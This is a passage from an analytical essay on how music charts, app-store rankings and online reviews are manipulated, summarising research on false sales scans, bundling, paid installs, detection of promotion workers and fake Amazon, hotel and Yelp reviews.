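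McCourt and Rothenbuhler had predicted lower turnover because they expected large companies to use the data to keep proven records on the charts. The figures fit that prediction, but they also fit a simpler explanation. The old system may have made records appear to climb and fade faster than they did, in which case an accurate count would lower turnover even if companies never used the data this way. A count of real sales should also produce high first entries, because committed fans buy an album in its first week. Under the old system, only six albums had entered at No. 1 in 35 years.

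The worst fears about new acts did not come true. Some new acts that fell in the first week began rising again in the second. In January 1992, Nirvana's *Nevermind*, which its label had expected to sell slowly, replaced a Michael Jackson album at No. 1.

Gaps in coverage can also reappear when customers change their habits. Molanphy told WNYC Studios' *Charting the Charts* that because of illegal downloading, the album chart no longer counted many young listeners, which helped musicians with older audiences. Bob Dylan, for example, had his first No. 1 album in thirty years. The chart was a poor guide to what people were listening to, even though nobody had corrupted a sales report.

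### False scans in Raleigh

Even with barcodes, the chart still relied on shops to report their sales, but a dishonest shop now had to scan records it hadn't sold, as the shop in Raleigh did in 1993. The size of the numbers it reported exposed it. On 2 February, Fine saw that it had reported 20 times as many sales of SWV's "I'm So Into You" as huge chain stores in New York or Los Angeles. Its figures for three other singles were 10 to 20 times those of any other outlet in the country.

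The old chart had no equivalent of this check. If a shop ranked a record No. 1 in 1990, Billboard could compare that only with other shops' rankings, which might differ because of local tastes. Sales figures made implausible claims visible, but they would not have exposed a fraud spread across many shops. If a promoter wanted 1,000 false sales, one shop reporting all of them would stand out, whereas 100 shops reporting ten extra copies each would probably pass unnoticed. The promoter would have to find and pay 100 shopkeepers, any of whom might reveal the scheme, so the new system made bribery more expensive even when it could not detect it.

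SoundScan only warned the shop, saying that the next person to supply false information would be "history". According to the Los Angeles Times, the shopkeeper may have acted at the urging of Rich Weinman, a New York marketer who had written to record companies suggesting that he could manipulate SoundScan's figures. Weinman said that his letter contained a typographical error and denied asking for false scans. The labels' parent companies denied any involvement. SoundScan had not acknowledged any earlier attempt at manipulation in its 21 months of supplying the chart, perhaps because such attempts were rare or because most were less clumsy.

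### Singles for 49 cents and albums for 99

Labels could still subsidise purchases after they lost the ability to buy favourable sales reports from shops. SoundScan regarded the free singles of 1992 as a short-term marketing ploy that did not distort the overall picture, and the practice grew. By the late 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Singles Only?*, labels were flooding shops with singles priced at 49 cents or less, instead of the usual several dollars, to push songs up the chart and attract radio programmers' attention.

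Billboard responded in late 1998 by letting songs enter the Hot 100 through radio play alone, even if labels had never released them as singles. Mayfield expected this to help thwart the discounting, since a discounted single now had to compete with every popular song on the radio. The change also let in hits such as the Goo Goo Dolls' "Iris", which had been missing from the chart because labels held back singles to make fans buy whole albums.

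Discounting returned when music began to be sold as downloads. HITS Daily Double, a music trade publication, described labels cutting a track's price to 69 cents when songs were competing for No. 1. Another of its articles defended the practice but acknowledged that many people considered it "faking" a sales position.

The album chart had a similar problem in May 2011, when Amazon sold Lady Gaga's *Born This Way* for 99 cents. Buyers paid that price for about 440,000 of the 1.1 million copies sold in its first week. Amazon funded the discount itself to attract customers to its music service, but the effect on the chart was the same as if a label had arranged it. On 21 November Billboard announced that it would no longer count albums priced below $3.49 during their first four weeks.

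The rule was meant to stop discounts from raising an album's chart position, but it also gave retailers a way to lower it. If a retailer sells a new album for $2.99, those sales don't count toward the chart, whether or not the label agreed to the price. MusicRow's *Weekly Register Has Chart Edict Armed Retailers With a New Weapon* (2012) speculated about the rule's unintended consequences for the balance between labels and shops.

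### Tickets, T-shirts and extra copies

A minimum price does little to stop bundling, in which an artist sells an album together with something that fans want more. In 2004 Prince included a copy of *Musicology* in the price of his concert tickets, and the copies counted towards the chart. Billboard then required artists to let ticket buyers choose whether to take the album. Taking it cost fans little, and bundles spread to T-shirts and other merchandise. Bon Jovi's *This House Is Not for Sale* returned to No. 1 in March 2018, 16 months after its release, because of a ticket offer, then fell to No. 169 a week later.

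A bundle is harder to judge than a false scan, because everyone who bought a Bon Jovi ticket was a real customer and presumably liked the band. But they chose to buy a ticket, and many of them might not have paid for the album separately. The size of the album's fall suggests that its chart position had briefly reflected demand for the tour.

Billboard first tried to regulate prices by requiring sellers, from January 2020, to also offer the merchandise on its own for less than the bundle. By July it had conceded that this was not enough. Since October 2020 it has not counted albums included in the price of a ticket or a piece of merchandise. For an album to count, fans must choose to add it to their purchase. That choice is closer to what the chart is supposed to measure than the price of the package is. But labels have continued to sell boxed sets containing a CD and a T-shirt, which can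 count as albums.

Fans can also inflate a chart without any inducement, by buying the same record repeatedly. The South Korean group BTS spent ten weeks at No. 1 on the Hot 100 in 2021 with "Butter", which regularly sold more than 100,000 downloads a week when few people still bought downloads. Some fans pooled money so that others in the United States could buy more copies. Unlike streaming bots or the unknown buyer of plays for "Earrings", these fans loved the music, but their extra copies made the song's audience look larger than it was.

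Billboard reportedly cut the number of weekly downloads of a song it would count per customer from four to one at the start of 2022. The limit depends on recognising each customer, and someone with several email addresses and payment cards may look like several people. Like ARIA's limit, it also still allows labels to sell the same fan different versions. The Ringer described deluxe editions and constant re-releases of a single song as legal ways for labels to raise their numbers.

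How much buying extra copies helps an album on the chart depends on how many streams count as one sale. In January 2026, Billboard cut the value of a purchase relative to subscribers' plays by a fifth. One copy of a 12-track album used to count as much as a subscriber playing it in full 104 times, and now counts as much as 83 full plays. A fan who buys four editions and never opens them still adds as much to the album's chart total as a subscriber who plays it in full 333 times.

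## Paid installs and the app store charts

App stores rank free apps partly by number of downloads, and a user can add to that number with a single tap. A high rank was valuable from the start. According to Digiday's *Putting Value on an Incentivized App Install*, an app that reached a store's top 25, or even its top 200, could expect a rush of new users.

Some developers allegedly used bots. MacRumors' *Apple Warns Developers Not to Manipulate App Store Rankings* (2012) relayed a claim from an online forum that one company charged $5,000 to download an app repeatedly until it reached the top 25, where real customers would find it. Others paid for installs through advertising networks such as Tapjoy, which placed the offers inside popular games and shared the fee with the games' owners.

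### From the developer to the user

Paid installs later became a business with several layers, which *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store* (Farooqi, Feal and colleagues, 2020) traced from end to end. A developer, or a marketing company working for one, pays a platform to advertise an offer, which names the app, the task and the reward. The platform distributes the offer through offer apps, which show users a long list of such tasks and pay them for each one they complete.

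Suppose a user installs a puzzle game this way. The developer has built a tracking company's software into the game, and it confirms that the user did the task. The platform and the offer app then each keep part of the payment, and the user gets the rest, often as a gift card. One tracking company charged developers three cents per user for its service.

Some platforms vetted their customers, asking for tax and bank details and sometimes thousands of dollars in advance. Others accepted a developer with $20 and no documents. RankApp, one of the platforms that did not vet customers, openly advertised that it could improve an app's rank on Google Play.

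To test paid installs, Farooqi and colleagues published a simple voice recorder on Google Play and ordered 500 installs from each of three platforms. They received 1,679, and two of the platforms delivered all of theirs within two hours. The app's public install count rose from zero to more than 1,000. But nearly half of the installs from RankApp, one of the three platforms, never sent any data, probably because the users never opened the app. Only seven people across all three platforms pressed the record button a day after installing the app.

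Many of these users seem to have done such tasks regularly. Depending on the platform, between 42% and 98% of the users had at least one other app with a word like "money", "reward" or "cash" in its name. Twenty installs came from phones in one small block of internet addresses, and 18 of those phones shared a wifi network.

The recorder is an extreme case, because it was dull and users only had to open it to qualify for the offer. Tapjoy, which sold rewarded downloads, reported that 30% of people who downloaded an app for a reward were still using it after 30 days. Google had less reason to overstate the value of these users. Nagayama and Woodward (2017) wrote in *Google Play's policy on incentivized ratings, reviews, and installs* that users who were paid to install an app generally stayed for less time and bought less than users who came through other channels, which still implies that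 some stayed. A paid install is weaker evidence of popularity than an ordinary one, but how much weaker depends on the app and the task.

### Paying for levels and purchases

Google's top charts take account of how people use an app, so installs without continued use do little for its rank. Many developers therefore paid for use as well. From March to June 2019, Farooqi and colleagues automated eight offer apps on an Android phone, scrolling through their lists and intercepting the data behind each offer. Using connections in eight countries, they found 2,126 offers for 922 apps. Just over half the offers required more than installing and opening an app.

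| Task | Share of offers | Average reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Install and open the app | 47% | $0.06 |
| Register an account | 11% | $0.34 |
| Use the app, for example by reaching level 10 | 37% | $0.50 |
| Buy something in the app | 5% | $2.98 |

Some campaigns paid users for tasks that closely matched particular charts. The music app Trebel paid users to register and download a song, and entered a top chart after the campaign began. The game *World on Fire* paid users to "make any purchase", and appeared in the chart of highest-revenue apps a few days later. Three months of offers cannot show whether developers changed their tasks as the stores changed their formulas.

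Counting app use made each fake event more expensive, because the average reward for a task inside an app was about nine times the reward for an install alone. But install rewards were so low that many companies could still afford the higher price. Paying 10,000 people the average reward to reach a set level in an app would cost $5,000.

The developer paid more than these rewards, which are what users could redeem after the platform and the offer app had taken their shares. Farooqi and colleagues compared the six-cent reward with an average of $1.22 for an install through ordinary advertising. The real price gap is therefore smaller than this comparison shows, though probably still wide.

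Developers also recovered some of the money they paid users. If a user receives $2.98 for buying a $1.99 item and the store keeps 30% of the sale, the developer recovers $1.39, so the reward costs $1.59. The chart still records a purchase. Users who play for hours also see advertisements, which can earn the developer money. Of the apps that paid for activity, 60% contained software from five or more advertising suppliers, compared with 25% of those that paid only for installs. One app paid users $0.67 to earn 850 points by watching videos and completing surveys, for which its developer could collect commissions. Farooqi and colleagues could not determine whether such income covered the cost of a campaign. Even if it covered only half, faking a measure based on use or revenue would cost less than the rewards themselves.

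### What the promoted apps gained

Farooqi and colleagues checked whether each app's public install count rose during its campaign. It rose for 12% of apps on vetted platforms and 16% on unvetted ones, but only 2% of 300 comparison apps over a similar period. They found it counterintuitive that the share was higher on the cheaper, unvetted platforms.

This may be because Google publishes only a minimum install count, such as 100 or 500, which changes only when an app reaches the next step. An app listed at 100 installs needs at most 400 more to reach 500, whereas an app listed at one million may need four million more to reach five million. Half the apps on RankApp had 100 installs or fewer, while typical apps on the vetted platforms had between 500,000 and a million. A small campaign could therefore change a new app's public count without changing an established app's. The comparison group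 included apps with more than a billion installs, so the eightfold difference between unvetted and comparison apps is partly due to their size.

Entry into the top charts is a better test because it does not depend on these steps. Farooqi and colleagues excluded apps that were already in a chart. By the end of their campaigns, 7.5% of the remaining apps on vetted platforms were in a chart, compared with 3.1% of the comparison apps. On unvetted platforms the figure was 2.5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Most offers on unvetted platforms asked only for an install, so this pattern is what one would expect if the charts reward use.

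But the apps on vetted platforms were typically around two years old and came from more established developers, who probably also bought ordinary advertising. Farooqi and colleagues acknowledged that this advertising could explain part of the result. The numbers are also small, with 24 promoted apps and eight comparison apps entering a chart.

The finding about investors calls for similar caution. Among developers matched to a funding database, 15.6% of those on vetted platforms raised money after a campaign, compared with 6.1% of the comparison group. The company behind the password manager Dashlane raised $110 million about two weeks after one of its campaigns ended. Investors rarely agree to a sum like that within two weeks, so the campaign is unlikely to have caused the investment. A company preparing to raise money may simply spend more on every kind of growth. The inflated figures could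 still mislead investors who relied on them.

The developer may not have ordered the paid installs. The offers included apps from Amazon, LinkedIn and Apple, which bans the practice in its own store. When Farooqi and colleagues wrote to the developers of 136 popular apps, only three replied, but all three said they had known nothing about the campaigns and were being defrauded. A marketing company can charge a client for ordinary installs, buy cheap paid ones and keep the difference. If a store then removes the app, it punishes the developer for the marketing company's fraud.

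### How promotion workers use their phones

Paid installs differ from ordinary ones mostly in what happens on the phone afterwards. Hernandez, Recabarren and colleagues (2021), in *RacketStore*, recorded this with the owners' consent. They used Facebook groups to recruit people who sold installs and reviews, and Instagram advertisements to recruit ordinary users. Participants received $1 for installing a monitoring app and 20 cents for each day they kept it. Every five seconds, the monitoring app recorded which app was on the screen, and every two minutes it recorded which accounts were on the phone. The data came from 803 devices, most of them in Pakistan, India and Bangladesh.

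Several obvious signs were poor ways to distinguish workers' phones from ordinary users' phones. Workers had an average of 78 apps installed and ordinary users had 65, and the two groups overlapped heavily in how many apps they opened each day. Many workers used the same phone for work and for their own messages, music and train tickets.

The phones differed far more in their accounts and reviews. Workers' phones held an average of 29 Gmail accounts, and one held 163, while no ordinary phone had more than ten. Each account can review an app only once, so the number of accounts on a phone limits how many reviews of that app it can produce. The accounts on a worker's phone had posted an average of 209 reviews, compared with two on an ordinary phone.

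Workers also reviewed apps sooner, an average of ten days after installing them, and posted a third of their reviews within a day. Ordinary users waited 85 days on average, although that figure comes from only 35 reviews. Google was still displaying more than 217,000 reviews from the workers' accounts when Hernandez and colleagues wrote up their results.

They then trained software to recognise workers' phones, using the 178 workers' phones and 88 ordinary phones that had supplied enough data. The best version flagged 93.8% of workers' phones (its recall), and 96.8% of the phones it flagged belonged to workers (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 95.3%. It wrongly flagged 1.4% of ordinary phones.

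These results would look much worse across a whole app store, where workers are rare. Suppose one phone in 1,000 belongs to a worker. Among a million phones, the software would correctly flag about 940 and wrongly flag about 14,000, so about 15 of every 16 flagged phones would belong to innocent people. A store could use a flag to justify looking more closely at an account, but not closing it. The sample also had only 88 ordinary phones, so the true error rate could be well above or below 1.4%.

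A second classifier judged whether someone had installed a particular app to promote it, and scored 99.7%, but Hernandez and colleagues had given it easy cases. Workers had advertised each promoted app in the Facebook groups, at least five workers had it on their phones, and no ordinary participant had installed it. Each ordinary app had at least 15,000 reviews and was on no worker's phone. These categories left out apps that both groups used and little-known apps that somebody simply liked. The score shows that the extremes are easy to separate, but it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would judge the cases in between.

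The approach has an advantage over looking for odd totals, because evading it would reduce what workers can earn from a phone. They would have to keep fewer accounts, wait longer before writing reviews and spend time using apps that do not interest them. But the software needs to know what people do on their phones, and few would want to send that information to a store. Hernandez and colleagues proposed running the software on the phone itself and reporting only suspicious activity.

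### Why one-star reviews might raise an app's rank

People who sell installs often sell reviews too, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* (Gu, Cao and Fang, 2026) covers every app that appeared in the top 1,500 of China's App Store between November 2018 and October 2019, with data on 40,570 apps and 58 million reviews. Apple had filtered out about 10% of the reviews. Gu and colleagues classified 86% of the filtered reviews, or about five million, as manipulated, using a language model among other methods.

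Doubling an app's manipulated five-star reviews was associated with an 11.1% improvement in its rank within a week, or 82 places. Doubling its manipulated one-star reviews, which a rival might post to damage it, was associated with a 9.2% improvement, or 68 places. Both pairs of figures imply an average rank of about 740. If the same percentages applied to an app in 50th place, it would rise by only about five places.

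Gu and colleagues suggest that readers recognize the fake complaints. Their text analysis found that false five-star reviews closely resembled honest ones, while false one-star reviews used noticeably different language. In their explanation, readers ignore the complaint, but the extra review still makes the app more visible, which helps it more than the complaint hurts it.

The language analysis shows that a computer can tell the fake complaints apart, but not that shoppers do, and many probably never read them. The explanation also fits poorly with the finding that manipulated reviews had weaker effects for paid apps and for apps other than games. Gu and colleagues attribute this to customers examining such apps more carefully. But careful customers should be better at spotting fake complaints, so one-star reviews should harm these apps less and raise them by more. Their explanation could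 still hold if visibility itself matters less for such apps, but that is an additional assumption.

A simpler possibility is that the fake reviewers also installed the app. People generally have to download an app from Apple's store before they can review it, so a rival who arranges 500 one-star reviews may also give the app 500 downloads. The app would then rise in a chart that counts downloads, whatever its ratings. This would explain why one-star and five-star reviews have such similar effects.

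The size of the effect also suggests that the reviews were not the only cause. Five million manipulated reviews, spread evenly over the apps and weeks, come to between two and three per app per week. They were certainly not spread evenly, but for many apps a doubling must have meant only a few extra reviews. Three more reviews are unlikely to lift an app by 82 places on their own, though the rise is more plausible if they were the visible part of a larger campaign that also included paid installs or advertising. Rivals may also choose to attack apps that are already rising, which would make one-star reviews appear to help.

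*Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* lists instrumental variables among its keywords. To separate cause from coincidence, researchers using this technique look for a factor that changes the number of fake reviews and affects an app's rank only through those reviews. The technique can account for rivals who target apps that are already rising. It fails if the factor also changes the number of paid installs, which is likely whenever the same sellers supply both reviews and installs. The data therefore support the claim that apps rose after receiving manipulated reviews, but they are weaker evidence that the reviews caused the rise, and weaker still as evidence of how. Randomly assigning fake reviews would settle the matter, but it would also mean deceiving real customers.

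The data also identify only the fake reviews that Apple eventually caught. Fakes that stayed in the store are counted as honest reviews, and their effects may be larger or smaller than those of the fakes Apple caught.

The effect of the fake reviews began to turn negative after about a month, as Apple removed them, but the whole process could take up to six months. The reversal might reflect the missing reviews, a penalty from Apple, or the end of a campaign. The correction took far longer than the day or so Spotify took to correct "Earrings", which gives an app time to gain real customers, and it may keep them after the fake reviews are gone.

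### Apple's ban and Google's filter

Apple and Google chose different rules for paid installs. Apple prohibits attempts to manipulate its charts, and in 2011 it began rejecting apps that contained offers to install other apps. Google announced in June 2017 that it would not automatically remove an app for using paid installs, because they could be a legitimate way to find customers. Nagayama and Woodward wrote that Google would instead filter out installs meant to manipulate an app's position, take offending apps off the top charts and remove them from the store if necessary.

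Google's rule depends on the developer's intent, which is hard to infer from an install. Two developers may each pay for 5,000 installs, one to find loyal players and the other to reach the top ten, and both counts will rise by 5,000. A store could avoid judging intent by excluding every paid install from its charts while still allowing developers to buy them. The tracking companies know which installs earned a reward, but the store would have to persuade them to share that information.

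The evidence from 2019 suggests that Google caught few paid installs. Farooqi and colleagues checked whether install counts fell, as they should if Google removed paid installs. Counts fell for 2% of the apps on unvetted platforms and for none on vetted ones. The test is imperfect because a small deduction would not show in the rounded public counts, and Google could have excluded installs from its charts without changing the counts. Still, the voice recorder's count passed 1,000, and promoted apps entered the charts.

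*Erasing Labor with Labor*, by Singh, Arun and colleagues, found 60 offer apps on Google Play in 2021 and 2022, with more than 160 million installs between them. The apps often cheated their users. Reviewers complained that they could never reach the minimum for a payout, or that the app refused to pay once they had. Some offer apps also seem to have inflated their own ratings, and one reviewer admitted to giving five stars "to get credits".

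Apple's ban had some effect on supply, since many of the platforms did not serve its store when Farooqi and colleagues studied them. The researchers recommended that Google adopt a similar ban. But events in 2026 cast doubt on how strictly Apple enforces its own. Freecash, an app that rewards people for trying other companies' apps, had 5.5 million downloads across the two stores in January, according to MacRumors' *Apple Removes Freecash App From App Store After Months of Data Harvesting* (2026). PPC Land's *Apple removes Freecash iOS app threatening a 100M rewarded UA channel* (2026) reported that the app stayed at number two in Apple's overall US chart for several weeks.

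Apple removed Freecash in April, after a journalist asked about it. Apple cited its rules against scams and misleading marketing, but not paid installs. The app's owner, Almedia, denied deceiving anyone. PocketGamer.biz's *Almedia's Freecash returns to Apple App Store following removal* (2026) reported that the app was back in both stores within months. So a business built on paying people to try apps operated openly and nearly topped the chart in a store that had begun to reject such offers fifteen years earlier.

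Fraud can be common among the apps that disappear from Apple's App Store even though most fraudulent apps stay available. *Demystifying Removed Apps in iOS App Store* (2021) looked at apps that had ranked in the top ten of a category shortly before they disappeared, and judged ranking fraud to be a reason in 67.6% of the cases it labelled. *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* instead started from 1,929 Apple apps with fake reviews, and found that only 131, or 6.8%, were no longer available. Apps with a larger share of fake reviews were not significantly more likely to have disappeared. In both studies the researchers had to infer why apps disappeared, because Apple does not publish the reasons, and some developers may have withdrawn their own apps.

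The stores' own figures are more recent but harder to interpret. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) states that in 2025 Apple kept nearly 11,500 apps off its charts and blocked almost 195 million of 1.3 billion ratings and reviews, or about 15%. For 2024, Apple (2025) reported just over 7,400 apps and 143 million of 1.2 billion ratings and reviews, or about 12%. Apple could have caught a larger share of the fraud in 2025, or there could have been more fraud to catch. In February 2026 Google reported blocking 160 million spam ratings and reviews the previous year, but gave no number for apps removed from its charts.

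Neither company has said how many paid installs it detected, so these totals don't show whether a ban works better than a filter. Someone could test this by publishing the same simple voice recorder in both stores, buying the same number of installs for each, and recording how far and for how long each app's rank moved. Farooqi and colleagues did part of this on Google Play in 2019, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of Apple's store.

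## Fake reviews and product ratings

Researchers can't simply count fake reviews, because a good fake reads like a real customer's review. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, described one attempt to find how the wording of fakes differs, in which researchers paid people online to write false praise for hotels. These fakes were vaguer than honest reviews about the hotels' layout. But the paid writers had never stayed there, whereas a hotel's manager knows its layout, so vagueness may not reveal fakes written by managers.

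Mayzlin and colleagues therefore looked for types of hotel that did suspiciously well or badly on a site where reviews were easy to fake, rather than trying to label individual reviews as fake.

### Hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia

In 2011, anyone with an email address could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night through its site in the previous six months. Mayzlin and colleagues collected the reviews of 2,931 American hotels listed on both sites.

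TripAdvisor's reviewers gave the average hotel 3.52 stars and Expedia's gave it 3.95. That gap alone would not measure faking, because the sites may attract different travellers. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore checked whether the gap was different for hotels with more to gain from cheating, or less to lose.

A fake review helps one hotel, but getting caught can hurt every hotel with the same owner. After an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor also removed reviews of other hotels in the Clare Inn's group. So a company that owns 41 hotels risks much more by faking reviews than a family that owns one. Independent hotels also have no parent brand threatening to punish them.

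The results fit this reasoning. The share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to the share on Expedia, was 2.4 percentage points higher for independent hotels than for chain hotels, and 3.1 points lower for hotels whose owners had several hotels. Together, the two differences come to about seven extra five-star reviews for a hotel with the average 120 TripAdvisor reviews. A typical hotel had 37 five-star reviews.

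Hotels also did worse on TripAdvisor if they had a competitor within half a kilometre. A hotel near an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more one-star and two-star reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 30 such reviews.

Mayzlin and colleagues conceded that TripAdvisor's users might like independent hotels more than Expedia's do. This difference in taste is a less convincing explanation for rating differences linked to ownership, since a guest at a Fairfield Inn can see the brand but usually doesn't know who owns the building. TripAdvisor's users also seem to have little reason to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door.

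The method reveals only differences between types of hotel. If every hotel had posted ten fake reviews, the comparison would have missed all of them, so it can't show what share of TripAdvisor's reviews were fake.

### The reviews that Yelp filtered out

Yelp's software filters out reviews that look suspicious. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) used these filtered reviews as a stand-in for fakes and found that they made up about 16% of restaurant reviews.

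Restaurants with few reviews, or with recent bad ones, had more suspicious praise. Chains had less of it, and restaurants facing more competition received more suspicious criticism. The filter itself could produce some of this pattern. If it is more likely to flag first-time reviewers, and they happen to favour little-known restaurants, those restaurants will appear to have more fake praise. But Luca and Zervas found support for their main results in a separate set of businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting trying to buy reviews. The findings on chains and competitors also agree with those from the hotels, where the method had quite different weaknesses.

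### Refunds in private Facebook groups

In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) watched Amazon sellers recruit reviewers, so they did not have to infer who was cheating. The sellers used private Facebook groups that anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020, the researchers found about 23 groups, each with some 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day. Many members probably belonged to more than one group. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but new ones soon appeared.

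A seller would post a photograph of a product, such as a vacuum sealer. To avoid leaving a trail for Amazon, the seller gave interested members search words instead of a link. The member found the product, bought it at full price, waited about ten days and posted a five-star review, preferably a long one with photographs. Amazon labelled the review a "Verified Purchase". The seller then refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid the reviewer a commission, which averaged $6.24.

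Suppose the vacuum sealer sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller refunds the reviewer's $25 and covers the sales tax and PayPal's fee, but gets $23 back from Amazon after an 8% commission. Including the cost of making the item, the review costs the seller about $19.40. A real sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs $24.40, a real sale earns $3, and the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. At the same price, sellers have more to gain from fake reviews of products that cost less to make.

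From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants scrolled through the groups and picked about 1,500 products more or less at random. They recorded the first and last request for each product, and He and colleagues tracked its reviews, price and sales rank on Amazon.

The campaigns worked for a while. The average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Ratings began to slip back after two weeks, and sales fell once the seller stopped recruiting. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results and had lost little of that gain two months after the campaigns ended.

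These figures do not isolate the effect of the reviews. Some of the extra sales were the reviewers' own purchases, and many sellers cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time.

### The purge of March 2020

Amazon eventually deleted 43% of the reviews on these products, compared with 23% on products for which He and colleagues had not seen anyone recruiting reviewers. But half of the deleted reviews had been up for at least 53 days, while half of the campaigns lasted six days or less.

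In mid-March 2020 Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual, and without the usual delay. Sellers who had just started campaigns to buy reviews found that the reviews they had paid for vanished or never appeared. He et al. compared 78 of these sellers' products with 1,412 products whose sellers had started campaigns at other times. Every seller in the comparison had tried to buy reviews, so differences between cheats and honest sellers don't distort it. Both groups had recruited reviewers, so the comparison probably also cancels out some of the reviewers' own purchases.

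*Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023) bases its final estimates on 48 unlucky products and 987 others matched on age, ratings and number of reviews. A lower sales rank number is better. The unlucky products' rank numbers rose by about 22%, while those of the other products ended up 31% lower than if they had followed the same path. A product ranked 10,000th would slip to about 12,200th without the reviews and climb to about 8,400th with them.

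The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a plausible range of 14% to 45%. The purge also came in mid-March 2020, when the pandemic disrupted American shopping. The method removes changes that affected all products equally, but demand for hair clippers and luggage surely moved in opposite directions. If the 48 unlucky products included too many that people had stopped buying, the estimate is too high. He repeated the analysis with false purge dates and found no effect. This makes a fluke less likely but doesn't rule out the pandemic as an explanation, since only the real purge coincided with its arrival.

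### Which sellers buy reviews

In Dellarocas's model, fake reviews make ratings more informative if better firms buy more of them. The Amazon sellers might seem to fit that case, because their products averaged 4.4 stars when He and colleagues first saw them recruiting reviewers, compared with 4.2 for competitors. But earlier campaigns may have inflated the 4.4. Few sellers were recruiting to get a new product its first reviews. The typical product had been on sale for five months and had 45 reviews, and sellers started recruiting in the first month for only 94 of the 1,500 products. Almost none of the products belonged to a well-known brand.

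After the campaigns ended, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. For products less than 60 days old, that share passed 20% within two months. Part of this rise would have happened even if no more customers had complained, because the fake reviews stopped. If half of a product's new reviews are fake five-star ones, the share of one-star reviews doubles when the fakes stop. The average rating is better evidence. Eight weeks after the last request, new reviews averaged 4.1 stars, down from 4.3 before the campaigns began.

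He et al. concluded that sellers of low-quality products were the main users of fake reviews. The products may instead have been ordinary, and customers may have rated them low because they had expected something better. He et al. argued that customers lose either way, because they have paid too much or missed a better product. But only the first explanation implies that worse firms buy more fake reviews.

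The wording of the complaints gives some evidence about which explanation is right. Software trained to distinguish one-star reviews written before a campaign from those written after it classified them correctly between 61% and 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The later reviews were more likely to contain words such as "broke" and "stop work", which suggest a bad product, but also "disappoint", which fits both explanations. Because cheaply made products also need fewer extra sales to recover the cost of a review, fake reviews more likely than not made Amazon's ratings less informative.

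### Misinformation and mistrust

Fake reviews can hurt shoppers by misleading them into buying bad products and by making them distrust the ratings of good ones. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, estimated the two effects separately. They asked Amazon shoppers how common they thought fake reviews were, and rewarded accurate answers. They used the answers and data on products with purchased reviews to build a model of how people shop, then simulated what would happen without the fake reviews, the distrust, or both.

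In a model described in UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, fake reviews raised unit sales by an average of 27.2% for products whose sellers bought them and cut honest sellers' unit sales by 4.4%. Honest sellers also lowered their prices to compete. The table shows results from a 2024 draft by Gandhi and colleagues, measured against a market with no fake reviews and full trust in reviews.

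| Simulated market | Consumer welfare | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fake reviews, but shoppers trust every rating | −0.8% | +0.7% |
| No fake reviews, but shoppers remain wary | +0.2% | −1.7% |
| Fake reviews and wary shoppers | −0.7% | −1.0% |

Nearly all the harm to shoppers came from misinformation. Wary shoppers also made mistakes, but usually small ones, such as choosing a slightly worse product. They also benefited from lower prices, because sellers can't charge much more for a high rating that people only half believe. The 2025 version is slightly less positive about mistrust and concludes that the lower prices largely offset the mistakes.

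The draft's text said that fake reviews slightly increased Amazon's revenue, but its table of simulated revenues showed a decrease. The 2025 version concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. Even so, Amazon has a weak incentive to remove them. If it deleted every fake review without telling anyone, shoppers would remain wary but would no longer be misled into buying, so revenue would fall further, from 1.0% to 1.7% below its level in a market where shoppers trust reviews. Amazon would earn the most if fake reviews were common and nobody suspected them. But these estimates cover only the short run. The paper cites research by Nosko and Tadelis, who found that people who have a bad experience with a seller are less likely to use the platform again.

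Amazon shoppers knew roughly how common fake reviews were, but they were poor at telling which sellers had bought them. They were especially suspicious of five-star ratings, which are a poor sign of manipulation, and paid little attention to the number of reviews, which is one of the better signs of a credible rating. Reading the reviews did not improve their guesses. This casts some doubt on Gu and colleagues' suggestion that people browsing an app store recognise fake complaints, although the Amazon shoppers were judging products with fake praise, not fake complaints.

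Akesson, Hahn and colleagues measured the effect of misinformation directly in an experiment reported in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*. They asked 10,000 people in the United Kingdom to choose one of five equally priced products on a copy of an Amazon page. One product was better than the rest and one was worse. Fake reviews led more people to choose a worse product, at an estimated cost of 12 cents for every dollar spent. This is much larger than the loss in the simulations, but the two figures are not comparable because the simulated loss is a share of everything shoppers gain from the market and includes the many who bought from honest sellers.

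### What a purchase requirement stops

Allowing only customers to post reviews stops the easiest fakes, such as a hotel owner opening 20 email accounts to write 20 reviews. Expedia also has a credit card transaction for every review, so the reviewer is not anonymous to the site.

The rule particularly discourages attacks on rivals. Anyone posting a one-star review of a competitor's $25 product has to pay the $25, and the competitor keeps most of it. The attacker also shares any benefit with every other seller of similar products. Gandhi and colleagues found that buying negative reviews of rivals was generally far less profitable than buying praise.

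Fake praise is harder to stop, because the seller and the reviewer are cooperating and the seller can refund the purchase outside the site. Of the reviews that Amazon deleted from the Facebook sellers' products, 98% were verified purchases, compared with 96% of those it left up, so the label was useless for telling the two apart. A hotel could probably fake Expedia reviews in a similar way by booking its own empty rooms, which would cost little more than Expedia's commission. If some hotels did this in 2011, Mayzlin and colleagues' comparison underestimates the faking on TripAdvisor.

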